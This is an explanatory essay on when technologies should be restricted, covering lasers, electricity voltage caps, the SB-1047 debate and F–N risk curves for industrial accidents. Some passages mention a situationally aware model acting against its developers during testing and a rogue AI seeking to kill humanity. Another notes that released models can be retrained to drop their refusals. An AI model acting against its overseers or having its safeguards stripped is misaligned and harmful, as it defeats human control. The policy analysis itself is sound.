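# Which technologies should be restricted or paused: severity and controllability thresholds, and where AI falls

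## Why the possibility of misuse cannot decide what to restrict

Technology restrictions are laws that limit who may make, own, sell or use a technology. They range from registration requirements to worldwide bans. Governments restrict explosives, poisons, dangerous pathogens, nuclear material and powerful lasers, but leave most other tools unrestricted, even though people also use those to commit crimes. Legislators, companies and campaigners disagree about how far to restrict artificial intelligence (AI). Some liken it to electricity and want rules only for particular uses. Others want governments to halt or prohibit the most advanced systems.

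Most of the technologies in dispute are *dual-use*, meaning people can use them to help or to harm. *Severity* is how large a harm would be if it happened, usually counted in deaths, injuries or money. *Probability* is how likely the harm is over a given period or number of uses. *Controllability* is whether people can detect a harm, stop it, keep it from spreading and undo it in time. A *threshold* is the level of harm, risk or capability at which a rule begins to apply. Danger is hard to measure, so regulators often attach the threshold to a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the danger. Speed limits, for example, use speed as a proxy for the risk of a fatal crash.

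### The argument from misuse

The possibility of misuse looks like a natural reason to restrict something. Taken alone it proves too much, as an argument in five steps brings out:

1. If the possibility of misuse were enough to justify a restriction, governments would be justified in restricting flashlights, kitchen knives and calculators. A burglar can work by flashlight, a knife can kill, and an embezzler needs to do sums.
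2. Governments would not be justified in restricting flashlights, kitchen knives and calculators on that ground.
3. So the possibility of misuse is not enough to justify a restriction.
4. Governments are nevertheless right to restrict some technologies, nerve gas among them.
5. So some further test has to separate the technologies that warrant restriction from those that do not.

Step 2 holds even though airports take kitchen knives from passengers. Someone could be stabbed in any kitchen, so that possibility alone cannot justify the airport rule. The rule is justified because people in an aircraft cabin cannot get away and help cannot reach them, and these are facts about controllability.

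Step 3 is weaker than it sounds, because it still allows possible misuse to justify restriction when combined with something else, such as deaths on a large scale. Without step 4, one could hold that no technology ever warrants restriction, in which case no further test would be needed. The first three steps do not support that view, however.

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the government's power to prevent crime is easier to abuse than its power to punish it, because almost any freedom can be said to make some crime easier. A ban on poison would be right, he wrote, if people bought it only to commit murder. But they also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and a rule aimed at murderers restricts these buyers too.

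Recent writers have applied the same argument to AI, sometimes drawing conclusions it doesn't support. RealClearPolicy's *AI Is a Tool, Not a Villain* (2022) compared AI to a hammer, which anyone can abuse and nobody outlaws, and held that existing laws already deal with many of the fears about AI. The comparison establishes step 3. It supports the further conclusion that AI needs no new rules only if the worst use of AI is about as bad, and about as easy to stop, as the worst use of a hammer. The comparison assumes this similarity, which is the point in dispute.

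Brian Williamson, a technology-policy consultant, made a better version of the argument in 2024 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He argued that a sharp knife is both more useful and more dangerous than a blunt one, and a perfectly safe knife would be useless, so a rule that removes the danger also removes the benefit. He wanted laws against specific harms such as mass surveillance, applied equally whether people or machines carry them out. This is a serious argument about what restrictions give up. But if, as he assumes, a tool's capacity for harm grows with its capacity for good, a sufficiently capable tool will be dangerous in a way that no knife is.

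### From punishing the misuser to a ban

A government that wants to act can respond in ways that differ in how early they take effect and how many harmless people they burden. Punishing the misuser comes latest and burdens no one else. Liability makes a company or a user pay for damage, which gives them a reason to prevent it. The World Economic Forum's *Why regulating AI can be surprisingly straightforward providing you have eternal vigilance* (2024) defended this approach for AI, arguing that the law already imposes liability for fraud, threats, discrimination and copyright infringement, so applying it need not add new burdens.

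Product standards apply before sale and set how manufacturers must build a product. Licences go further and require permission, often after training or inspection. Limits on access keep a product from some buyers, or from the general public, while leaving it available to professionals. A pause temporarily halts the development or deployment of a technology, with or without stated conditions for ending it, while a ban has no planned end.

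American laws on burglars' tools apply the first response to ordinary objects. Florida makes it a felony to possess any tool with intent to use it in a burglary or trespass. The definition covers even a flashlight, so only the intent requirement limits the offense. In *Latimore v. State* (Warner, 2000), a night watchman had caught a man trying to pull the radio out of a pickup truck, and police found a seven-inch flashlight on him. Nobody had seen him hold it or noticed any light from the truck, so the court threw out his conviction for possessing burglary tools. Chief Judge Warner contrasted this with an earlier Florida case in which police caught a man jumping a fence in an area of frequent burglaries, with a screwdriver in his hand and socks over his hands. That conduct showed his intent, so the screwdriver counted as a burglary tool.

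Courts in other states have defined burglary tools differently. The Rhode Island court in *State v. Widenski* (1929) held that ordinary carpenter's tools fall under the statute when someone holds them with unlawful intent. Oregon courts have given more weight to the object itself. The case notes to Oregon Revised Statutes' *Possession of a burglary tool or theft device* record decisions that a rock, a brick and a beer bottle used to smash a jeweller's window were not burglary tools. In Texas, which has a wider law on "criminal instruments", the court in *Eodice v. State* (1987) held that an object's design or adaptation must make it peculiarly suited to a crime, and that being usable in one is not enough.

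None of these courts accepted that a tool's potential for criminal use was enough to punish someone for possessing it. They didn't need to, because a burglary does limited harm, the police can often catch the burglar afterwards, and the owner can usually replace what was stolen. Society can therefore wait until someone shows intent. Where a single act could do irreparable damage, waiting is far more dangerous, and the case for restricting the tool itself is stronger.

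### Flashlights, lasers and the milliwatt

A flashlight and a laser pointer both emit light, fit in a pocket and can dazzle someone. Governments regulate the output of the pointer and mostly ignore that of the flashlight because the two beams spread differently. Public Health England's safety guide *Laser radiation* (2017) explains that light from a bulb spreads out rapidly, while a laser beam stays narrow enough to make a small spot 100 metres away.

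Suppose a flashlight emits one watt of light, spread over a disc one metre across. A wide-open pupil, about 7 millimetres in diameter, catches roughly 0.05 milliwatts (mW, thousandths of a watt). A laser pointer with a 1 mW beam emits a thousandth as much light as the flashlight, but all of it can enter the pupil, so the eye receives twenty times as much. The eye then focuses the narrow beam to a tiny point on the retina.

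Regulators therefore sort lasers into classes by power, which they use as a proxy for the risk of eye injury. The American and international schemes use slightly different names for the classes.

| Class (US name) | Highest power, visible continuous beam | Danger to the eye | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (I) | Below the safe-exposure limit | None, even from long viewing | Open sale |
| 2 (II) | 1 mW | Very low unless someone stares into the beam | Highest class that Public Health England advises for pointers sold to the public |
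| 3R (IIIa) | 5 mW | Low for short, accidental exposure | US limit for laser pointers |
| 3B (IIIb) | 500 mW | Injury from the beam and from reflections | No legal US sale as a pointer; key switch and interlock connector required |
| 4 (IV) | No upper limit | Injury to eyes and skin; fire hazard | Unsuitable for consumers; key switch and interlock connector required |

The 1 mW figure comes from a formula for the safe power of a narrow visible beam, 0.7 × t^(−1/4) milliwatts, where t is the exposure in seconds (Schulmeister and Jean, 2010, *The risk of retinal injury from Class 2 and visible Class 3R*). Standard-setters assumed that a dazzled person would blink or turn away within a quarter of a second, and putting t = 0.25 into the formula gives 0.99, or about 1 mW. The formula therefore accounts for both severity and the time a person has to react.

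The assumption about blinking was mostly wrong. *Results from two research projects concerning aversion responses* (Reidenbach, 2005) tested the blink reflex in 2,250 volunteers with lasers and bright LEDs and found it in only about 18 percent of cases. In a companion study, fewer than 5 percent of 796 volunteers moved their head or eyes away. Older experiments with flash lamps had produced blinks in about 80 percent of subjects, probably because a flash lights the whole retina and a laser only a small part of it.

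Even so, the 1 mW limit survived the German results because it did not depend entirely on people reacting in time. In the formula, the safe power falls very slowly as exposure lengthens, so the safe power for five seconds is about half that for a quarter of a second. The limit also has a wide margin. For a quarter-second exposure, it is about a tenth of the power that injured the retina in half of the exposures in experiments on monkeys. Schulmeister and Jean concluded that Class 2 lasers are safe because of their low power, not the blink, and that 1 mW should cause no burn for exposures up to about five seconds. Longer staring into blue or green beams can still do chemical damage.

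According to *Keeping an eye on safety*, a 2013 brochure from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the 2008 European standard added that labels should include an instruction not to stare into the beam. Instructions help somewhat. In one follow-up test, 34 percent of the volunteers who had received instructions closed their eyes, compared with 14 percent of those who had not.

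The American limit for pointers is looser. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Important Information for Laser Pointer Manufacturers*, sets it at 5 mW, five times the quarter-second exposure limit, which leaves a thinner safety margin. A 5 mW beam carries about half the power that caused injury in half of the monkey exposures, and it would exceed the injury level on a more pessimistic model of how tightly the eye focuses the beam. The case for allowing it rests largely on experience. Schulmeister and Jean point to many thousands of accidental exposures at work with no reported retinal injuries, except where people looked into the beam on purpose. Two competent regulators can evidently set limits for the same hazard that differ by a factor of five, depending on how much they value a brighter dot.

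Natural reactions are unlikely to give adequate protection from lasers above 5 mW, so the FDA bars Class IIIb lasers from sale as pointers, and customs officers can seize them at the border. The FDA does not ban these lasers outright. Laboratories and light shows need strong beams, and the federal standard, in eCFR's *Laser products*, requires manufacturers to keep accessible radiation to the lowest class that the product needs to function. Several states also require operators of Class IIIb lasers to register.

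A limit on a pointer's power works only if someone measures that power, because customers cannot judge it by looking. Public Health England's staff found that a significant proportion of the pointers they examined were Class 3B, and that labels were often wrong. A product limit also does not deal with every misuse. FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026) counted 10,994 reports from pilots in 2025 of lasers shone at their aircraft. This is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. The United States therefore uses both product limits and criminal penalties, which address different dangers.

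### The ban on lasers built to blind

At the far end of the scale, governments banned blinding laser weapons. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), added to a 1980 United Nations convention on conventional weapons, prohibits states from using laser weapons designed to blind people permanently or transferring them to anyone. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, noted that this was the first time since 1868 that states had prohibited a weapon before anyone used it on a battlefield.

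The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Blinding laser weapons* bases its case on the same two tests as the pointer rules, severity and time to react, and the weapons do far worse on both. A hit on the central retina destroys it and no surgery can repair it, whereas about 60 percent of war casualties survive and fully recover. The beam is silent and invisible and can blind in a millionth of a second, so the victim has no time to react. Goggles do not solve the problem, because a weapon can fire at several wavelengths, and goggles that blocked them all would leave the wearer unable to see.

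Armies rely on lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) conceded that some of these devices differ little in technical specification from the weapons it wanted banned, so the ban could not depend on a laser's power. The report proposed distinguishing them by function, mission and intent. The negotiators settled on design. Doswald-Beck records that the French delegation took "specifically designed" to mean designed exclusively to blind, which would have exempted any weapon with a second use. The final text rules out that reading by covering weapons for which blinding is only one of several combat functions.

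The United States still opposed any protocol on blinding lasers in January 1995, because it feared one would restrict its legitimate military lasers, but it reversed its position that September. The final text leaves rangefinders legal and exempts blinding that occurs as a side effect of lawful use, though states must train their forces to avoid such blinding. Ten states also wanted to prohibit production. Four objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate, so the protocol still allows states to build the weapons it bans them from using.

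## Electricity, motors and the case for regulating only uses

Diplomats could ban blinding lasers and leave rangefinders legal because the two devices serve different purposes. Electricity, the steam engine and the computer each have many purposes. Many opponents of AI restrictions put AI in the same group and conclude that laws should govern its uses rather than the underlying technology.

Economists call an invention of this kind a *general-purpose technology*. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, gave such technologies three characteristics: industries across the economy use them as inputs, they have a lot of room to improve, and their improvement makes research in other industries more productive. The paper's examples were the steam engine, the electric motor, semiconductors and computers.

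Governments seldom ban general-purpose technologies outright, partly because these technologies have no close substitutes, a criterion that Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey add to the definition in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. People would switch to ballpoints if felt-tip pens were banned, but a ban on electricity would stop most of the machines that run on it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that firms already innovate too little around general-purpose technologies because they don't collect the full benefit of their own research. Better motors also benefit appliance makers, for example, and better appliances benefit motor makers. A restriction would presumably reduce innovation further, and that loss would be invisible.

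It is also hard to judge early on how much a ban would sacrifice. According to Bekar and colleagues, the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly was one by 1990, so a legislator who banned it in 1950 would have thought little was being lost. None of these characteristics concerns danger, though. The same economists name biotechnology as an early candidate for general-purpose status, yet governments restrict the deadliest pathogens. If AI is a general-purpose technology, a broad ban would sacrifice large benefits, but some part of AI could still be dangerous enough to restrict.

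### Motors and blenders

In December 2023 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer with stakes in several AI start-ups, argued for regulating only uses. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) distinguishes technologies from applications. Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor was a technology, and a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. Ng argued that a regulator can sensibly weigh the benefits and risks of blenders, but not of motors in general, because motors have so many uses. Similarly, an AI model still being tested in a company's data centre is a technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when engineers build it into a product such as software for medical diagnosis. Ng wanted rules for medical devices, loan underwriting, self-driving cars and social media.

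Ng objected to judging a model's risk by the amount of computation used to train it, as a White House executive order had recently done. He compared this to regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can drive an electric car, and a 2-horsepower motor can drive a powerful blender. Ng granted that the bigger motor can do more damage, but he argued that either could go into a dangerous medical device, run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or steer a nuclear weapon, so the law should regulate the devices and the weapons. Similarly, both small and large AI models can give bad medical advice or generate disinformation.

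Ng accepted stricter rules for riskier applications and proposed basing them on the kind of application and its number of users. A chat service with 100 million users would face more requirements than a research project with 100. He also wanted large platforms to be open to outside scrutiny and government agencies to get more money to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

In 2024, Ng added the example of guided bombs to the argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an open letter against SB-1047, a California bill on large AI models that the governor later vetoed. On Ng's reading, the bill could make a developer liable if someone else used its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. He compared this to a law that made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use of a motor. Manufacturers would close or make motors too small to be useful, he argued. The law might prevent some guided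 bombs, but society would also lose blenders, electric vehicles and dialysis machines. Ng was willing to ban whole classes of application, including some munitions, but he denied that anyone can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the laboratory Answer.AI, opposed the same bill. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024) likened a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. He argued that the maker of a browser cannot ensure that nobody does harm with it, and that if the law held the maker responsible anyway, only large companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make browsers. He wanted regulators to concentrate on high-risk uses in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. A later essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), recommended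 that laws cover AI systems rather than models. He then learned from a California legislative committee that the bill's definition of AI was originally meant to do this, and that the version he had criticised contained an error.

Howard's browser comparison fits AI better than Ng's motor comparison in one respect. People use browsers directly, as they do chatbots, while motors mostly reach the public inside other products. But browsers are an awkward example of a tool that governments leave alone, because American export rules in the 1990s limited the strength of the encryption in browsers sold abroad.

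The proposal to regulate only uses is older than the current generation of models. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni defended it in *Point: Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, which proposed leaving AI research free and having existing agencies regulate its applications. Regulating only uses can still be quite strict, since his first rule for applications was a ban on AI weapons.

### The campaign to cap voltage

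Electricity is a useful test because people proposed limiting the technology itself. In the 1880s Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current, which flows one way, at about 110 volts. George Westinghouse's company sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The company sent this current through the streets at 1,000 volts or more, and a transformer lowered the voltage before it entered a house. New York had few rules about overhead wires. Some wires with crumbling insulation carried up to 6,000 volts, and people who touched them died.

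In June 1888 an electrical engineer named Harold Brown asked the city's Board of Electrical Control to limit alternating current to 300 volts. To prove the danger, he gave a public demonstration at Columbia College that July. A dog survived shocks of up to 1,000 volts of direct current, and then 330 volts of alternating current killed it. Critics objected that the earlier shocks had weakened the animal, so a few days later Brown killed three more dogs with alternating current alone. In December he killed calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory. In a circular that month, he asked for laws to keep the "executioner's current" out of homes and streets, and again proposed a limit of 300 volts.

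The idea gained force in October 1889, when a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street in front of thousands of people. A few days later, city Health Department inspectors tested nine circuits. They recommended limiting alternating current to 260 volts, according to Brown's letter to Edison of November 7, 1889.

That month Edison joined in publicly. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, he called for a limit of 600 or 700 volts on direct current and said he would personally prefer to prohibit alternating current entirely. He rejected the popular remedy of burying the wires, which he thought would only move the deaths into manholes, shops and houses. He compared it to trying to make a nitroglycerine factory safe by putting it underground. He wanted electricity regulated the way the city regulated steam boilers, by limiting the pressure and sending inspectors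 to check it.

Each of these limits would have ruled out Westinghouse's system as it then worked without affecting Edison's network in New York, which never exceeded 220 volts. Brown failed to get his limit in New York. Virginia's legislature considered a bill against high-voltage alternating current in February 1890, but that failed too. The bill's opponents told legislators that only two of the fourteen Virginia cities and towns with electricity used Edison's system (Hughes, 1958, *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*).

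These efforts failed partly because people distrusted the campaigners. Westinghouse claimed to have taken orders for 48,000 lights in October 1888 alone, while the Edison company had reported 44,000 for a whole year, so Edison's side had a lot to gain from a safety law. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* printed 45 letters from Brown's files that showed him working with Westinghouse's rivals. In one, dated February 19, 1889, the Edison company's treasurer, Hastings, asked Brown to send his pamphlet to a list of Missouri officials.

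The evidence against alternating current was also poor. Brown publicly blamed it for thirty deaths, but Westinghouse's agents, who were not neutral either, investigated and found only one that it might have caused. Still, the danger was real. The Edison Papers project at Rutgers University counts at least five deaths from high-voltage lines in New York in the last four months of 1889, and it says Edison sincerely believed that such voltages did not belong in public streets.

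Cost probably mattered most in the end. Brown assured his readers that a 300-volt limit would require only about twice as much additional wire. Edison admitted that companies used high voltages to save copper. He calculated that splitting a 2,000-volt circuit of forty street lamps into four circuits of 500 volts would take two and a half times as much. For carrying power over a distance, both figures are far too low. The power a line delivers is its voltage times its current, P = VI, while the power it wastes as heat is the square of the current times the resistance of the wire, I²R. At a lower voltage the line needs more current to deliver the same power, and the wire has to be thicker to keep the waste down. For the same power, distance and loss, the weight of metal rises with the inverse square of the voltage:

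metal needed ∝ 1/V²

Cutting the voltage from 1,000 to 300 therefore multiplies the metal a line needs by (1,000/300)², or about eleven. Edison built many small power stations close to their customers, which worked in dense city districts but was expensive elsewhere. Long-distance lines now run at hundreds of thousands of volts. Under a cap of 700 volts, a line that now runs at 350,000 volts would need 250,000 times as much metal, so nobody would build it. Edison knew more about electric lighting than almost anyone, yet in 1889 he could see no commercial or scientific justification for high voltages. In the 1890s new utilities increasingly chose alternating current because it was cheaper to build and run. Edison's own company merged with a competitor in 1892, and the merged company sold alternating current too.

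### The rules that electricity got instead

Electricity was still regulated, even though the voltage caps were defeated. After Feeks's death, New York ordered companies to take down dangerous overhead lines, and city crews began cutting them down in December 1889. Many streets stayed dark for the rest of the winter. This was in effect a local pause, and it shows how quickly the city had come to depend on a technology that was less than ten years old there.

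Britain had regulated electricity supply earlier, through its Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which Edison quoted with approval. The Act let the Board of Trade set binding safety rules for companies licensed to supply electricity. Local authorities could add their own by-laws, with penalties, if the Board confirmed them.

In the United States, fire insurers took the lead because they paid for fire damage. In 1894, with their backing, the engineer William Henry Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products. It became Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers, engineers and architects agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897. States and cities later wrote versions of it into law and licensed electricians.

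These rules set voltage limits that depend on the place. The American code generally allows no more than 120 volts on household circuits for lamps and small appliances, while a transmission line a few miles away may carry thousands of times as much. Edison was right that high voltage kills, but he wrongly supposed that protecting people required forbidding it everywhere. Transformers, insulation and distance could keep it away from them.

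This history supports Ng's view that a cap on a technology can do great damage, but not his advice to regulate only applications. The wiring in a wall must meet the electrical code whatever will be plugged into it, and Underwriters Laboratories tests motors separately from the appliances that contain them. A badly made motor can catch fire in any appliance, so it makes sense to deal with that hazard once, in the motor. A rule about blenders can deal with the hazard of their sharp blades.

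Governments have regulated railway equipment as well as its effects. In 1893 Congress required railways to fit trains with air brakes and automatic couplers, largely to protect workers, and since 1971 federal standards have covered the track itself. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* is therefore not quite right that, with the railways and the telegraph, governments regulated effects such as freight rates and worker safety and left the tracks and switches alone. Even a government that cares only about effects may find it easiest to prevent them by regulating equipment.

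*How should AI be regulated?*, an essay in the newsletter *Computing and Society*, argues, like Ng, that AI is too vague a thing to regulate. It proposes a middle option between restriction and no policy at all, in which governments bring competing companies together to negotiate technical standards, as railway companies once did over the width of their tracks. Its example for AI is watermarking, which would help teachers detect essays written by chatbots, but no company will adopt it alone. The first electrical code came about in much this way, but the insurers had a strong reason to make it work because they lost money whenever a building burned. A standard for AI would need a backer with a similarly strong reason to make it work.

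### Limits by size

Some laws regulate machines by size and work tolerably well, although Ng's horsepower example suggests that such laws would be absurd. The European Union's intermediate motorcycle licence covers machines of up to 35 kilowatts, or about 47 horsepower. American hobbyists must register drones that weigh more than 250 grams. Ng could fairly answer that these rules regulate applications, since nobody needs a motorcycle licence to run the same engine in a water pump.

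Edison's boilers are a harder case for the view that only uses should be regulated. New York limited their pressure and inspected them, even though the steam engine is one of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's own examples of a general-purpose technology. A boiler that bursts can kill the people near it whatever it powers, so pressure is a good proxy for the danger. Horsepower is a bad proxy for a motor's danger, which depends mostly on what someone attaches to it. The key-switch rule for powerful lasers follows the same reasoning as the boiler rules, because the beam can blind people in a laboratory or at a light show.

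The dispute over large AI models depends partly on whether training computation is more like horsepower or steam pressure. If larger models bring dangers that smaller ones lack, regardless of how people use them, a rule based on size makes sense. Ng's comparison assumes that larger models bring no such dangers.

### A tool whose uses nobody can list

Another objection is that turning a general AI model into a specific application takes much less work than doing the same with a motor. Someone has to design and build a guided bomb around its motor, which takes time, materials and usually a factory. This gives the authorities a manufacturer to inspect and a chance to intervene. The user of an AI model can supply the purpose in a sentence, and the same product may then act as a tutor, a programmer or a fraudster's assistant.

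Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, made this objection to a Canadian parliamentary committee in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said that nobody can count all the uses of a tool like ChatGPT, which might be used in healthcare one day and space exploration the next, and that regulating such a model one use at a time would be a losing game of whac-a-mole. He wanted to keep rules for applications, which he argued complement rules for models. Brookings, which favours regulating effects, concedes that AI will have so many applications that nearly every part of government would have to oversee it.

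Ng counts a chat system as an application, but a general chatbot has no particular use that a regulator could assess in the way he recommends for blenders. His proposal to regulate by reach would put the most popular chatbots under the strictest rules, which is fairly close to regulating the largest models. Reach is a sensible measure for disinformation, since more readers usually mean more harm, but a poor one for weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause serious harm.

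### Danger before any use

Harris also argued that some extreme risks come from the model itself. His example was a model that is highly aware of its situation and can orient itself in the world. The worry is that such a model might act against its developers' wishes while they are still testing it, a risk that an unused electric motor does not pose. A model being tested in a data centre is a technology under Ng's definitions, so a law that covered only applications would not apply to it.

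Ng replied that this danger is vanishingly small, and gave a hypothetical calculation of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a century. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts this goal at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other leading systems fail to notice and stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone at less than 1 in 100. Multiplying these upper limits gives 1 in 10 million.

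Ng deserves credit for writing the numbers down, because readers can now see which of them matter. He called his assumptions debatable, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each of the three estimates is too low by a factor of ten, the result becomes 1 in 10,000. Multiplying them is also valid only if each probability takes the earlier steps as given. If a leading system has gone rogue because of a flaw in a training method that its competitors share, the other systems may have the same flaw, and the chance that they fail to raise the alarm could be much higher than 1 in 100. The calculation also covers only one way a model could kill everyone, and a model could do a great deal of damage without doing so.

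Supporters and opponents of restriction can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Ng acknowledged in his letter that once a model is openly available to download, there is no known defence against someone retraining it to comply. Ng thought this made it unreasonable to hold developers responsible for misuse. Someone who thinks misuse could be catastrophic can reply that if nobody can make a model safe after its release, any check has to happen before it.

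### The burden on harmless uses

Defenders of Ng's position can reasonably reply that a limit on motors affects everything with a motor in it, while a rule about blenders affects only blenders. The voltage cap shows how much harm such a broad limit can do, and how little of it even an expert may foresee. Restrictions on models may also stop the wrong people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", have argued that safety is not a property of a model. As *How should AI be regulated?* summarises their case, determined attackers can get around a model's safeguards, which also discourage legitimate users.

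Companies can exploit safety rules as well. Ng warned that large AI companies were promoting fear to win licensing requirements that smaller competitors could not meet. Edison's company tried something similar in the 1880s. But the wires were dangerous regardless of its motives, and a company can be right about a danger even when the remedy it proposes serves its own interests.

The burden of regulation depends on the kind of rule. Edison's cap would have made long-distance transmission impractical, while boiler inspection cost factory owners some money but let them keep using steam. A duty to test a model before release, or to guard it against theft, is more like inspection than a cap, although Howard feared that even reporting duties would be too much for small open-source developers. Ng's motor argument is strong against a cap on what models can do or unlimited liability for misuse, but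 much weaker against inspection, and he himself wanted government to look more closely at the largest platforms.

The comparison with electricity is least reliable where the possible harm is greatest. High-voltage wires killed people one or a few at a time. Insurers could count the fires, engineers could find the causes, and the next edition of the electrical code could address them. Governments could let the technology spread first and improve the rules later because no single mistake was very large. Whether they can treat AI the same way depends on how bad its worst accidents and misuses could be, which can't be judged from how versatile the technology is.

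## How much harm counts: deaths, damage and frequency

Decades before anyone trained a large AI model, regulators of chemical plants had to decide how severe and how likely an accident must be to justify restrictions. A tank of liquefied gas is useful, but an accident could kill hundreds of people nearby. A law against any site that could kill fifty people would close much of the chemical industry, so regulators look at how often an accident is likely to happen as well as how many people it would kill.

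### Drawing the limit

Engineers plot these two quantities on an *F–N curve*. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a plant can fail in two ways. A leak that kills 5 people happens on average once in 1,000 years, and an explosion that kills 100 happens once in 100,000 years. For any N up to 5, both accidents count, so F is 0.00101 a year. From 6 to 100, only the explosion counts, so F drops to 0.00001. Because F includes all accidents with N or more deaths, an operator can't make a danger look negligible by dividing it into many narrow ones, such as accidents with exactly 50 deaths and accidents with exactly 51.

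A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph, and a plant exceeds it if any part of the plant's curve lies above the line. The usual formula, given in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, is:

F(N) = C/N^a

*C* is the frequency the regulator accepts for accidents that kill at least one person, and *a* determines how fast the accepted frequency falls as the number of deaths grows. The Dutch criterion for hazardous plants sets *C* at 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) per year and *a* at 2.

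*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This benchmark is a single point, so extending it to other numbers of deaths means choosing a slope, a, for the line F = C/Nᵃ, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. If a = 1, C is 50/5,000, or 0.01. If a = 2, C is 50²/5,000, or 0.5.

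| Deaths (N or more) | Dutch criterion | British benchmark, a = 1 | British benchmark, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Once in 2.5 million years | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | Once in 1 billion years | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 2 million years |

The plant with the leak and the explosion easily passes the British test, because it kills 50 or more people only once in 100,000 years. It fails the Dutch test because its explosion is a hundred times too frequent.

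At 50 deaths the two countries' figures differ by a factor of 500, partly because they serve different purposes. The British figure marks the point beyond which a risk is intolerable. The Dutch line is a reference, and authorities must justify their decision whether a plant is above or below it. The British figure is based on the risk from the oil and gas installations on Canvey Island in the Thames, which ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. HSE warned that the benchmark might not suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, so copying it into an AI law would need further argument.

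### What the slope means

When a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare, which engineers call a risk-neutral limit. When a = 2, it has to be a hundred times as rare, which makes the limit risk-averse.

For a plant with only one possible accident, the Dutch criterion allows an accident that kills one person once in 1,000 years, an average of 0.001 deaths a year. It allows an accident that kills 1,000 people once in a billion years, an average of 0.000001 deaths a year. In effect, each death in the larger accident counts a thousand times as much.

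The usual defence of this weighting is that the public minds a thousand deaths in one explosion more than a thousand deaths in separate car crashes. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for major-hazard sites, quotes a similar view that when companies argue that a safety measure costs too much, the answer should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". One can object that each victim loses as much in either case, and that money spent preventing the rare disaster might have saved more people on the roads. A better defence may be that a large enough disaster overwhelms the hospitals and emergency services that would have kept down the toll of a small one.

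Dutch flood-defence advisers also reached a slope of 2, but they started from uncertainty in the yearly death toll. They proposed limiting the expected number of deaths a year plus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from year to year. A hazard with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of killing one person and a hazard with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing a hundred both cause 0.01 deaths a year on average, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and about 1 for the second. The proposed measure is therefore roughly ten times as high for the second hazard.

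The advisers then divided a national allowance among separate sites. If there are 1,000 sites, and each would cause the same number of deaths if it failed, the calculation reproduces the Dutch criterion of 10⁻³/N² per site. With ten sites, the limit for each could be a hundred times as high. Anyone who wanted such a limit for AI would have to say whether it applied to a model, a company or the whole industry. The calculation also assumes that sites fail independently, which may not hold for AI models that share a training method.

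The same advisers adjusted their limits for consent. They accepted a yearly death risk of about 1 in 100 for mountaineers, who choose the danger and enjoy it, but only 1 in a million for people who live near a factory and get nothing from it. Many of the people an AI-assisted attack might kill would be more like the factory's neighbours than the mountaineers, although some would have benefited from AI.

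### Limits that rarely become bans

A plant that exceeds a limit usually stays open. For a member of the public, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable, but companies must keep reducing them until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

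HSE says its limits on risk to individuals "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. Regulators are less strict about risks to groups than their numbers suggest. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says its policy is not to enforce reductions where the only concern is societal risk, meaning the chance of many deaths at once, but to look to companies to make low-cost improvements voluntarily. In the Netherlands, Stibbe's *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act*, a law firm's guide to the rules in force since January 2024, explains that a binding limit of 1 in a million a year protects each person in a home or school. National law sets no standard value for the risk of killing ten or more people together. Municipalities only have to take that risk into account within "focus areas" around the hazard. Some authorities still want a number for comparison, and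 Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* puts the reference value for group risk into the province's own policy rules.

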